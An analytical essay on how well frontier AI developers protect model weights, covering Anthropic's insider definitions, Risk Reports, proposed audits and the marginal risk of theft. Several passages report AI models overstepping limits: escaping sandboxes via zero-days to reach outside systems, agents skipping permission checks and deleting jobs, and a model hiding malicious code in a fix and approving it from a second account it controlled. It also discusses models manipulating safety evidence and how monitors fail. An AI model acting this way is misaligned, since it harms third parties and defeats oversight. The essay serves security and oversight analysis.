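RAND's scale, which Google uses, assigns insiders such as disgruntled employees to SL3. A system that met ASL-3 as Anthropic defined it in version 2.2 could therefore stop criminal syndicates and still fall short of SL3, despite the similar names.

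### The chief executive and the model as insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer contains the wording that Habryka and Karnofsky argued about. It doesn't list the groups in scope, define an insider or include a rule about staff at cloud companies. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones, but doesn't specify which thieves they should stop. Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage. He had also concluded from the dispute that a policy as detailed as version 2.2 was probably a bad idea, and Anthropic's rewrite followed that conclusion.

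Insider threats receive more attention at the automated-research threshold, where Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would need controls or monitoring for employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", and for its most privileged engineers.

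An insider can misuse a model without stealing a copy. Staff often have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and some can alter the model itself. The chief executive could order others to misuse those tools or alter the model. Anthropic therefore recommends an internal usage policy that even the chief executive can't bypass.

The chief executive appears only in these recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic does plan to search records of AI development for threats, including worrying behavior by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", but it doesn't say whether this includes the chief executive, who approves its Risk Reports. If an employee reports the Responsible Scaling Officer for breaking the policy, a board member must be among those who receive the report. The policy has no such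 rule for reports about the chief executive.

The plan's mention of AI systems reverses part of Anthropic's reasoning from May 2025, when it cited sabotage by AI as a reason it didn't need to protect the weights from its engineers. Anthropic now looks for both dangers in the same records, as two kinds of insider risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes weight security among the measures for blocking harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

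A model fits the old definition of a sophisticated insider better than any employee does, because it can run only on a system that processes its weights. It works around the clock and may write much of the software meant to contain it. The two-person rule depends on how well the second person understands what the model has written, and using one AI to monitor another works only if the two don't share the same fault. Anthropic accepts that by the time AI can automate research, models may produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and that developers must consider whether the models have manipulated that evidence.

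### Wording that would settle the dispute

Habryka suggested three repairs to version 2.2, starting with the one he liked best. Anthropic could state openly that major cloud companies are an exception, use a different word from "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the word. Any of these would have been enough to show whether executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft were in scope. A complete repair would also have to deal with bribed engineers, people who could request access, and the size of the excluded group. A clause like this one, which no developer has adopted, would do so:

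> We aim to be highly protected against theft by employees of Anthropic, and of any company that hosts our models, unless we have authorized them to handle unencrypted weights or they can obtain that authorization on request. This exclusion covers fewer than 150 people. We do not claim the same protection against a theft that a hosting company's senior management orders. Attacks in which an outsider takes over an excluded person's account are in scope, but attacks that an excluded person willingly helps are not.

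The figure of 150 is invented, and a developer might prefer to give a range. A thief would learn very little from a rough number, while employees and auditors who knew the real one could object if it grew. The clause reflects the same basic choices that Karnofsky described, so Anthropic could publish it without promising more than it believed it had already promised. A stricter developer could delete the sentence about senior management, but would then need hardware that protects the weights from the owner of the building.

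Anthropic would also need to state whether its commitments cover theft by its own models. It could treat a model as an excluded insider and acknowledge that it doesn't claim to be highly protected against such theft. Or it could put the model in scope and show that the egress limits and approval rules still work when the model it wants to contain is the one requesting access.

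## Whether developers meet their weight-security commitments

Anthropic has said since May 2025 that it meets its ASL-3 Security Standard. An outsider checking this claim has to ask whether the company does what the standard requires, whether the protections would stop the thieves the standard covers, and whether the public evidence is good enough to answer those two questions.

The same security failure can break one developer's commitment but not another's, depending on the wording. Anthropic committed to a result, which is to be highly protected against most of the attackers in scope. If a criminal gang could easily steal the weights, Anthropic has broken that commitment no matter how many controls it has installed. OpenAI committed to a list of practices for models at its High threshold, so it could follow the whole list, lose the weights to the same gang and still have met its commitment.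 Google DeepMind only recommends a security level, so it can fall short of that level without breaking a commitment.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic seems to have published more about its weight security than any other leading developer, mainly in an appendix to the Risk Reports it began issuing in February 2026. The first report listed ten "notable" controls, including four that were already prominent in Anthropic's 2025 announcement: egress limits, a second person's approval, a ban on unapproved software, and physical security keys.

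The other six mostly make a stolen login less useful. Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. Sensitive operations fail if requested from outside approved network locations. Storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights outside Anthropic's perimeter. Anthropic also separates networks of different sensitivity and uses automated tools to look for anomalies in its logs.

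An ordinary gang would have trouble with these layers. If it tricks an engineer into typing a password into a fake login page, it can't use the password without the physical key, which works only with the genuine site. If it copies the digital token that keeps the engineer logged in, its requests fail because they come from the wrong network. Taking over the engineer's laptop works better because the laptop is an approved device in an approved location, but the gang still has to get past the software ban, the second approver, the egress limit and the log monitoring.

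A dishonest engineer starts from that position without hacking anything and can give a colleague a believable reason to approve the request, so the same ten controls can be strong against a gang and weak against an insider. In the February report, Anthropic excluded both sophisticated insiders and targeted state attacks, and wrote that stopping them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

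The February appendix explains what each control is for, but Anthropic didn't publish how often its testers got past the controls, how long they went unnoticed, or how many of the systems that hold weights have each control. It wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its program with general standards such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. Neither involves testing whether a capable criminal group could steal a weight file of several terabytes.

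Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, listed the same ten controls as the February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, points out that Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six. In February, only the entry on two-person approval had a visible redaction.

This doesn't show that the controls got weaker, because Anthropic may have found more gaps or begun to write down exceptions it already knew about. It also has good reason to keep secret any weakness that a thief could use. But an exception to the egress limit, which has to work when everything else has failed, would matter more than an exception to the rule on approved devices. Without knowing which controls have exceptions, readers can't judge how much protection is left.

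Anthropic also conceded in August that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several new zero-day exploits. It can't know its rivals' defenses in detail, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Its claim about itself is more credible, because a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives thieves more places to attack. Models improve faster than defenses do. And as the company closes other ways of getting at its models' abilities, with stricter customer checks and obstacles to distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. If this is right, a company could meet its standard one year and miss it the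 next without removing any controls, because whether weights are "highly protected" depends on the attackers as well as the defenses.

Meanwhile, the models those defenses protect have improved. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it offers only to invited customers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and complained that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3". Remaining at ASL-3 is consistent with Anthropic's current policy, which no longer commits the company to stronger security.

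In an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability, but that this standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models". By mid-July, Anthropic was using Model 2.

The August report describes two lapses in which a safeguard was missing while Anthropic believed it was working. In the first, a setting switched off the bioweapon classifiers for Anthropic's contractors, and about 50,000 people chatted with its models without them over eleven months. The same setting switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is, so nothing in the logs alerted anyone. In the second, old instructions caused AI agents to skip permission checks, and the agents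 ran unmonitored on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Neither lapse involved a known theft of weights, and the controls that failed were different ones. The lapses still weaken the case for assuming that the controls a company lists are working. A company can install a control, describe it accurately and not notice that it is off in part of its systems.

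### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

OpenAI's public evidence consists mostly of statements that safeguards exist. For GPT-6 Astra, it gave no test results for the encryption and access controls that protect checkpoints. Its list of security practices for High models includes outside audits, and such a list is fairly easy to check. However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an audit of its weight protections against the list.

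*Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders in September 2026. Limiting a model to trusted users makes sense only if nobody else can get the weights. Google's framework recommends Security Level 2+ for a model that reaches its critical level for hacking, but the company doesn't seem to have published an assessment of whether its systems meet that security level.

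| Developer and standard | Does it meet the written standard? | Would the protections stop the attackers named? | What can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | The company says so; no outside confirmation seems to be public | Probably many ordinary gangs; less certain for gangs that use AI to find zero-days | Ten controls, with caveats to six withheld |
| OpenAI, High | No published audit | The standard specifies no particular attackers | A list of required practices |
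| OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI has not published a general standard | The measures for Astra come with no list of attackers | Two anti-theft measures, without test results |
| Google DeepMind, Security Level 2+ | A recommendation, which Google can replace with its own judgment | Google has published no results | The text of the framework |

xAI's 2025 claim that it could already stop a motivated non-state attacker is clear enough to be wrong, which is a virtue, but it too came from the company that would be embarrassed if it failed.

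### The ratings reported in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-step scale. The newspaper described both companies as highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Mehta (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. She considered even SL3 far too low to stop a state like China.

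Rosen agrees with the two anonymous sources, which makes the rating more credible, though she may have seen much of the same evidence. A rating of "at or just below" SL3 leaves open whether either company reaches that level, and the accounts don't identify which measures either one lacks.

Even a firm finding of "below SL3" wouldn't prove that Anthropic had broken its commitment, because SL3 also covers the insiders whom Anthropic excludes. If the missing protection were one against criminal groups, the finding would be evidence of a breach. OpenAI's High standard doesn't commit it to any RAND level, so the rating can't show a breach by OpenAI either.

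A single security rating for a whole company also hides differences among its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies, not to individual models. An unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2 may be stored in fewer places than the commercial models that cloud companies host, which would make it easier to guard, or it may be open to more researchers for experiments. The model a thief would most want could therefore be better or worse protected than the company's rating suggests.

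Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That doesn't settle whether the rating is right, because anyone can apply RAND's published scale, including people who have worked with the company. The objection would be strong if RAND had rated the company from the outside. The reply also doesn't weaken the main warning, because Anthropic had conceded in its August report that it couldn't stop advanced state hackers.

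Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She acknowledges that this could slow model development. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise. This would help companies judge their security as well as improve it, because a company that hasn't seen how the best state hackers work can't be very confident about what would stop them.

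Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Current law leaves a gap, because a developer whose framework requires only SL3 or specifies no security level can be highly vulnerable to attack by a nation-state without breaking California's rules.

### Outside reviewers and what they could see

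Ratings based on a company's public documents mostly measure how much it discloses. They are useful, since a company with no published security plan gives nobody a reason to trust it. But these ratings may favor companies that don't disclose their exceptions, because a company that admits to six can look worse than one that admits to none. Reviews are more informative when the reviewer had access inside the company.

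A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring how its models behave inside the company. They found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic reported that none was as severe as the weaknesses it already knew about. Mowshowitz was reassured at first, but then decided this was not reassuring at all, because it meant the known weaknesses were worse.

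Weight security lacks this kind of evidence. The tester attacked a working system for a stated period, and the public learned roughly what happened. But the exercise tested whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, not whether a criminal group could steal the weights. METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research assessment also drew on confidential data, but it dealt with the models' capabilities.

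Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the rest since April, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic did include Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. A model with internal access can notice that the company has withheld something, and Mowshowitz reads Claude's comments as a sign that Anthropic blacked out one item entirely. But Anthropic trains Claude and decides what it sees, so the review can't substitute for an independent one.

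### What the incidents of 2026 exposed

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day, according to ai.rud.is. Nobody obtained the weights, and no customer data leaked.

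Disabling the key ended the contractors' access. It would not have done so if they had stolen a copy of the weights, so this was not a failure of the ASL-3 controls on weights. But people with no obvious state backing did get access to a restricted model through a supplier, and two weeks of use could have helped someone distill it. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided that they noticeably improve the copy's abilities. Mowshowitz thought distillation was the main concern in this case.

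On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment and had gone on to reach Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* summarizes the case. The incident was not a theft of OpenAI's weights.

The incident bears on weight security because a sealed test environment relies on the same kind of barrier that keeps weight files from leaving. The models also found and used the zero-day on their own, and Anthropic's protections are supposed to stop a criminal group with a model like that, unless the group has a state's resources or backing.

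After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces these to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. The models were running without their hacking safeguards, as intended, but weren't supposed to have internet access. As in OpenAI's case, nobody took the developer's weights.

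The time taken to detect the incidents matters most for a weight-security standard. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. ai.rud.is notes that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in a category of traffic where its monitors read 0.2% of conversations.

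Egress limits only help if someone notices the thief before the copy is complete. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, the invented figure used earlier. Under a cap of 5 megabits per second, copying them takes 37 days, which is long enough if defenders find intruders within two weeks but not if they need three months. For the copy to take more than three months, the cap would have to be below about 2 megabits per second, and lower still if the thief can compress the files. Anthropic presumably watches the systems that hold weights more closely than it watched its tests, but it hasn't published the cap or how long its staff need to detect an intruder, and both are needed to judge whether the limit works.

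In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten runs the model took unauthorized action against real targets. In the most serious attempt, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for an open-source program, then used a second account it controlled to approve its own change. Anthropic's two-person approval rule for weight access depends on the second approver being a different, independent person, so a thief who controls two accounts defeats it. Physical security keys make it hard for someone outside the company to control two accounts, but they help less against software already running on two employees' machines.

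These incidents revealed no theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That is mildly encouraging, but a competent spy would try to leave no trace. The companies also have reasons to keep a theft quiet, and California's SB 53 usually allows them to do so.

### What an audit would need to show

An audit of the written standard should begin with an inventory of every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, unreleased models and the copies at cloud companies. The auditor would then check which controls are on for each copy and who has permission to bypass them. The contractor lapse shows why checking a sample isn't enough. If one location in a hundred lacks a control and an auditor picks 50 at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is about 60%. Checking about 300 would cut that to 5%, but software that tests every location daily would be cheaper and would also catch settings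 changed after the audit.

For a company that promises a result, as Anthropic does, the auditor also has to test whether thieves could succeed. The attack team should have the same resources as the strongest gang in scope, including the best AI hacking tools that gang could get. Some tests should start from a hijacked laptop or a technician at a cloud company, where the defenses are weakest. The team would try to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights. The auditor would record how far the team got before anyone noticed, and compare the time the defenders took with the time the egress limit gave them.

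Anthropic has already published a comparison of this kind for its classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outside researchers who took part in its bug bounties between April and September 2026. Anthropic declared the goal met on October 6. The comparison is far from independent, but unlike the weight-security appendix, it specifies an opponent and a test.

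The auditor would need access to non-public information. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of how Anthropic assessed the biological and chemical risks of Mythos 5.1, argues that a third-party assessor should get all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion, along with answers to follow-up questions. The assessor could then publish a verdict without publishing the data. This arrangement suits weight security well. A reviewer who had read the six hidden caveats could state whether any of them opens a route for an attacker in scope, and a "no" would not help anyone trying to steal the weights.

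A public verdict would have to state the date, the models and sites covered, the attackers simulated and the number of remaining exceptions. It should report separately whether the company follows its policy and whether the simulated attackers failed, so that the company couldn't present a clean paperwork review as proof of security. The company shouldn't be able to choose a reviewer who depends on its business, and the reviewer would have to repeat the work when the company puts a much more capable model behind the same defenses.

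January would be an early occasion for such an audit at Anthropic. According to CyberScoop, Amodei could then extend the company's six-week delay if its "safety and security progress" doesn't satisfy him. An outside reviewer's finding on what a gang could steal would give him and everyone else a way to measure that progress.

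## How much a theft would add to the danger

An audit can establish whether a criminal gang could steal a model's weights, but how much harm the theft would do depends on what the gang could get without stealing anything. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other available models already pose. Skeptics of weight security think a theft adds little risk because anyone can download a model a few months behind the best, a rival company can train its own model on a leading model's answers, and criminals can misuse the leading model through an ordinary account.

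### How far behind open-weight models are

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, stealing a closed model gives a thief only those months of advantage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates of this lag. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) covers CAISI's spring test of another Chinese model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's results for hacking. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, combines 17 benchmarks.

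| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Signal and Syntax, on CAISI's test of May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General ability | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
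| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These estimates all fall between 3 and 10 months. Part of the spread comes from the tests. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers trained on the public ones or tuned their models to them. But people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open models, and a faulty setup there would exaggerate the lag.

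Most of the figures also give the age of the closed model that the best open model now matches, not the time open models will need to catch up with the best closed one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. Someone who stole the 60-point model would have had a lead of unknown length, because no open model had reached that score. Epoch AI puts the average gap in early 2026 at four months, but in points it was about as wide as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

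The skeptics got their best evidence from GLM-5.3, released in summer 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview that April, describing it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, was also strong at building complete exploits. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

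Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but others found much the same ability. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

A thief who took Mythos Preview in April would therefore have been only about five months ahead of people who waited for GLM-5.3. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already argued that criminals would do more with a model they could run privately, without guardrails, than with one that Anthropic keeps restricted. Blanco also relays that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack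 to GLM-5.3. I consider this weak evidence, since only a few weeks had passed and victims rarely learn which model an attacker ran.

### Getting the abilities without the weights

Distillation is the cheapest way for a rival to catch up, and US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), treats distillation as one of seven kinds of harm. The only misuse of Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models in the report was a case of illicit distillation.

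People disagree about how closely distilled models match the originals. A White House memorandum of April 2026 held that they fall short of the originals' full performance and only appear to match it on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which got no comment from the developer, Z.ai. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the next model, that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been doing it since 2019.

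A theft could be worth more if Z.ai depends on distillation, because American companies can lengthen the lag by blocking it, and a stolen model would then stay ahead for longer. If Z.ai depends on its own skill, the lag will stay short whatever those companies do.

Criminals and spies also misuse AI models without having the weights. Anthropic's threat report describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A Russian espionage group had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until no product detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic found this hacking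 only on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not on its stronger ones.

The easiest way to get help with a biological weapon may have been to get a job as an Anthropic contractor, which would have been far easier than getting terabytes of stolen weights past an egress limit. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors for eleven months, during which they had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The companies that supplied the contractors did the vetting, and many could not have screened out even what Anthropic calls "CB-1 threat actors", apparently the less skilled weapon-makers it plans for. The Next Web adds that, by Anthropic's account, someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, whose work is to provoke harmful answers.

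Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and it now thinks it is more likely to have other gaps of this kind.

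The lapse supports the skeptics, since thousands of poorly vetted people could use a model that thieves could not reach. But because Anthropic still controlled the weights, it could turn the classifiers back on and search months-old transcripts, which it would not have had after a theft.

### What only a theft provides

Skeptics compare a stolen model with an open-weight model, which has no safeguards but is months behind, and with an ordinary account, which gives access to a more capable model but is subject to the developer's safeguards. Only a theft, or a very good distillation, gives someone the best available capabilities with nobody monitoring their use. Anthropic stopped every operation in its threat report, but it could not have stopped any of them if the attackers had been running their own copies of the model.

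How much those months matter depends on what the model can do, and a model may lag by a different amount in a dangerous ability than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. In July, American and British testers tried Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. CAISI scored it at 32%, better than GLM-5.2, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did not achieve the most severe result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. To a criminal who needed a working attack, Kimi K3 would have been a poor substitute for a stolen model, however close their general scores were.

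That advantage lasted weeks or months, until GLM-5.3 began building complete exploits. A lag in a single skill can evidently close suddenly, and nobody reliably predicted that this one would. AISI had warned that its figures could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Biology is the larger gap in the evidence. The first thresholds that called for stronger weight security concerned biological and chemical weapons, but the measured lags of open-weight models in dangerous abilities are all for hacking. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about anything else. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail in helping a novice make a pathogen.

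Published lags also leave out models that developers haven't released, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans in August to offer to outsiders, according to Axios. A thief's lead starts once the weights are worth stealing, which can be before release. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, someone who stole it at the start would have been ten months ahead. Model 2 is modest evidence for a large hidden lead, since The Next Web puts its advantage over Mythos 5 at roughly 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, with wide margins of error. Anthropic also hadn't run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, so less was known about what a thief would be getting.

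The past frequency of each kind of misuse is also a poor guide to the marginal risk of a theft. Attackers have used accounts, stolen keys and distillation because these were easy, and Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes those routes. Each success with the other safeguards therefore raises that risk.

### A lag of three months and a lag of eighteen

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose a new model can help people carry out a catastrophic attack. The chance of such an attack is 0.01% a month while the developer holds the only copies. It rises to 0.1% a month once unguarded copies of an equally capable model are circulating, whether thieves took the weights or another developer published its own. The table adds up the monthly chances over two years for two cases, one where the weights are never stolen and one where thieves steal them on the first day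 and circulate them.

| Lag before an open-weight model catches up | Without a theft | With a theft | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.13% | 2.40% | 0.27 points |
| 18 months | 0.78% | 2.40% | 1.62 points |

The added risk is the lag multiplied by 0.09 percentage points, the difference between the two monthly chances. With a three-month lag, a theft raises the two-year risk by about an eighth, and most of the danger comes from the open-weight model. With an eighteen-month lag, a theft triples the two-year risk. Published estimates of the lag are closer to three months. An eighteen-month lag could apply to an ability that open-weight developers struggle to reproduce, or to a model that its developer never releases.

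Even if theft accounts for only a small share of the risk, it can justify spending a lot on security. If better protection cuts the chance of a theft from 20% to 5%, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the protection is worth about $400 million with the short lag and $2.4 billion with the long one.

Two of my assumptions favor the skeptics. The first is that someone publishes an equally capable model on schedule. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it did safety work, and another developer might never release its weights. The second is that there is only one theft. Intruders who stay in the network can take each new model as it appears, so they are always three months ahead. If four models in a row each brought a new danger of this size, the thefts would add about 1.1 points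 instead of 0.27.

Another assumption, that a stolen model would spread widely, exaggerates the danger, because a government that stole a model would probably not share it. The danger from the government's own use of the model would need a separate calculation. The lag would matter there too, since a state that can build a comparable model within three months has less reason to steal one.

### How everyone can excuse weak security at once

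Marginal-risk reasoning can be correct for each developer and still leave all of them badly protected. Suppose, hypothetically, that three developers have equally dangerous models, and that each has a 50% chance of losing its weights in a given year with weak security and a 5% chance with strong security. If all three have weak security, the chance of at least one theft is 87.5%. If one upgrades, the chance falls only to about 76%, so each developer can truthfully say that expensive security of its own would barely help. If all three upgraded, the chance would fall to about 14%.

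The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind let them take rivals' safeguards into account. Closed developers point to open-weight models as the reason that theft matters less, while developers of open-weight models can argue that thieves or distillers would spread the abilities of closed models anyway.

A developer can also make this argument again for each new model. If each is only 10% more dangerous than the best one already available, no single release looks like a big step, but five in a row make the danger about 61% greater. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one that OpenAI uses for biology, captures that total increase. A developer needs it to judge how dangerous its model is, but also needs the marginal comparison to judge how much a theft would add to the danger, and so whether securing that model would do any good.

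A comparison with a substitute fairly measures the danger a theft adds only if the substitute matches the stolen model in the dangerous ability itself and is free to download, not just poorly secured. A developer that relied on this comparison could name the substitute and publish the test results so that others could check its claim.

### Measurements that would settle it

For biology, the most direct evidence would come from a trial that gave novices different kinds of help with harmless laboratory tasks. One group would use the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. A second would use the frontier model through an ordinary account with all its safeguards on, and could try to get around them. A third would use the frontier model without safeguards, as a thief could. A theft adds whatever the third group achieves beyond the better of the other two. The trial would be expensive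 because each group would need hundreds of people.

The lead is easier to measure for hacking, because testers can run the same tasks on every model, but they don't know when a developer first had the ability in-house. Developers could record when an internal model first passes a set of private tests and report the date in confidence to CAISI or AISI, which would then note when an open-weight model passes them. The gap between the two dates would measure the thief's lead from when the developer first had the ability. If no open-weight model has passed yet, the gap would count as at least the time elapsed so far, so that the longest leads aren't left out of the average.

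A developer could also distill its own model to measure how much capability an outsider could copy this way. It would train a smaller model on as many of the original's answers as an outsider could plausibly collect, then test the copy for dangerous abilities. If the copy did nearly as well as the original, protecting the weights would achieve little until the developer also made distillation harder. If the copy wrote good code but failed at building exploits or planning laboratory work, the skeptics' argument about rivals would be much weaker.

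The results would soon be out of date. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within weeks of each other, but testing them would have led to very different conclusions about exploits. A developer that wanted to relax its security because the lag was short would therefore need a measurement for each dangerous ability and each new generation of models. AISI could start soonest, since it already runs the same hacking tests on open and closed models and would mainly have to add unreleased models and biology tasks.
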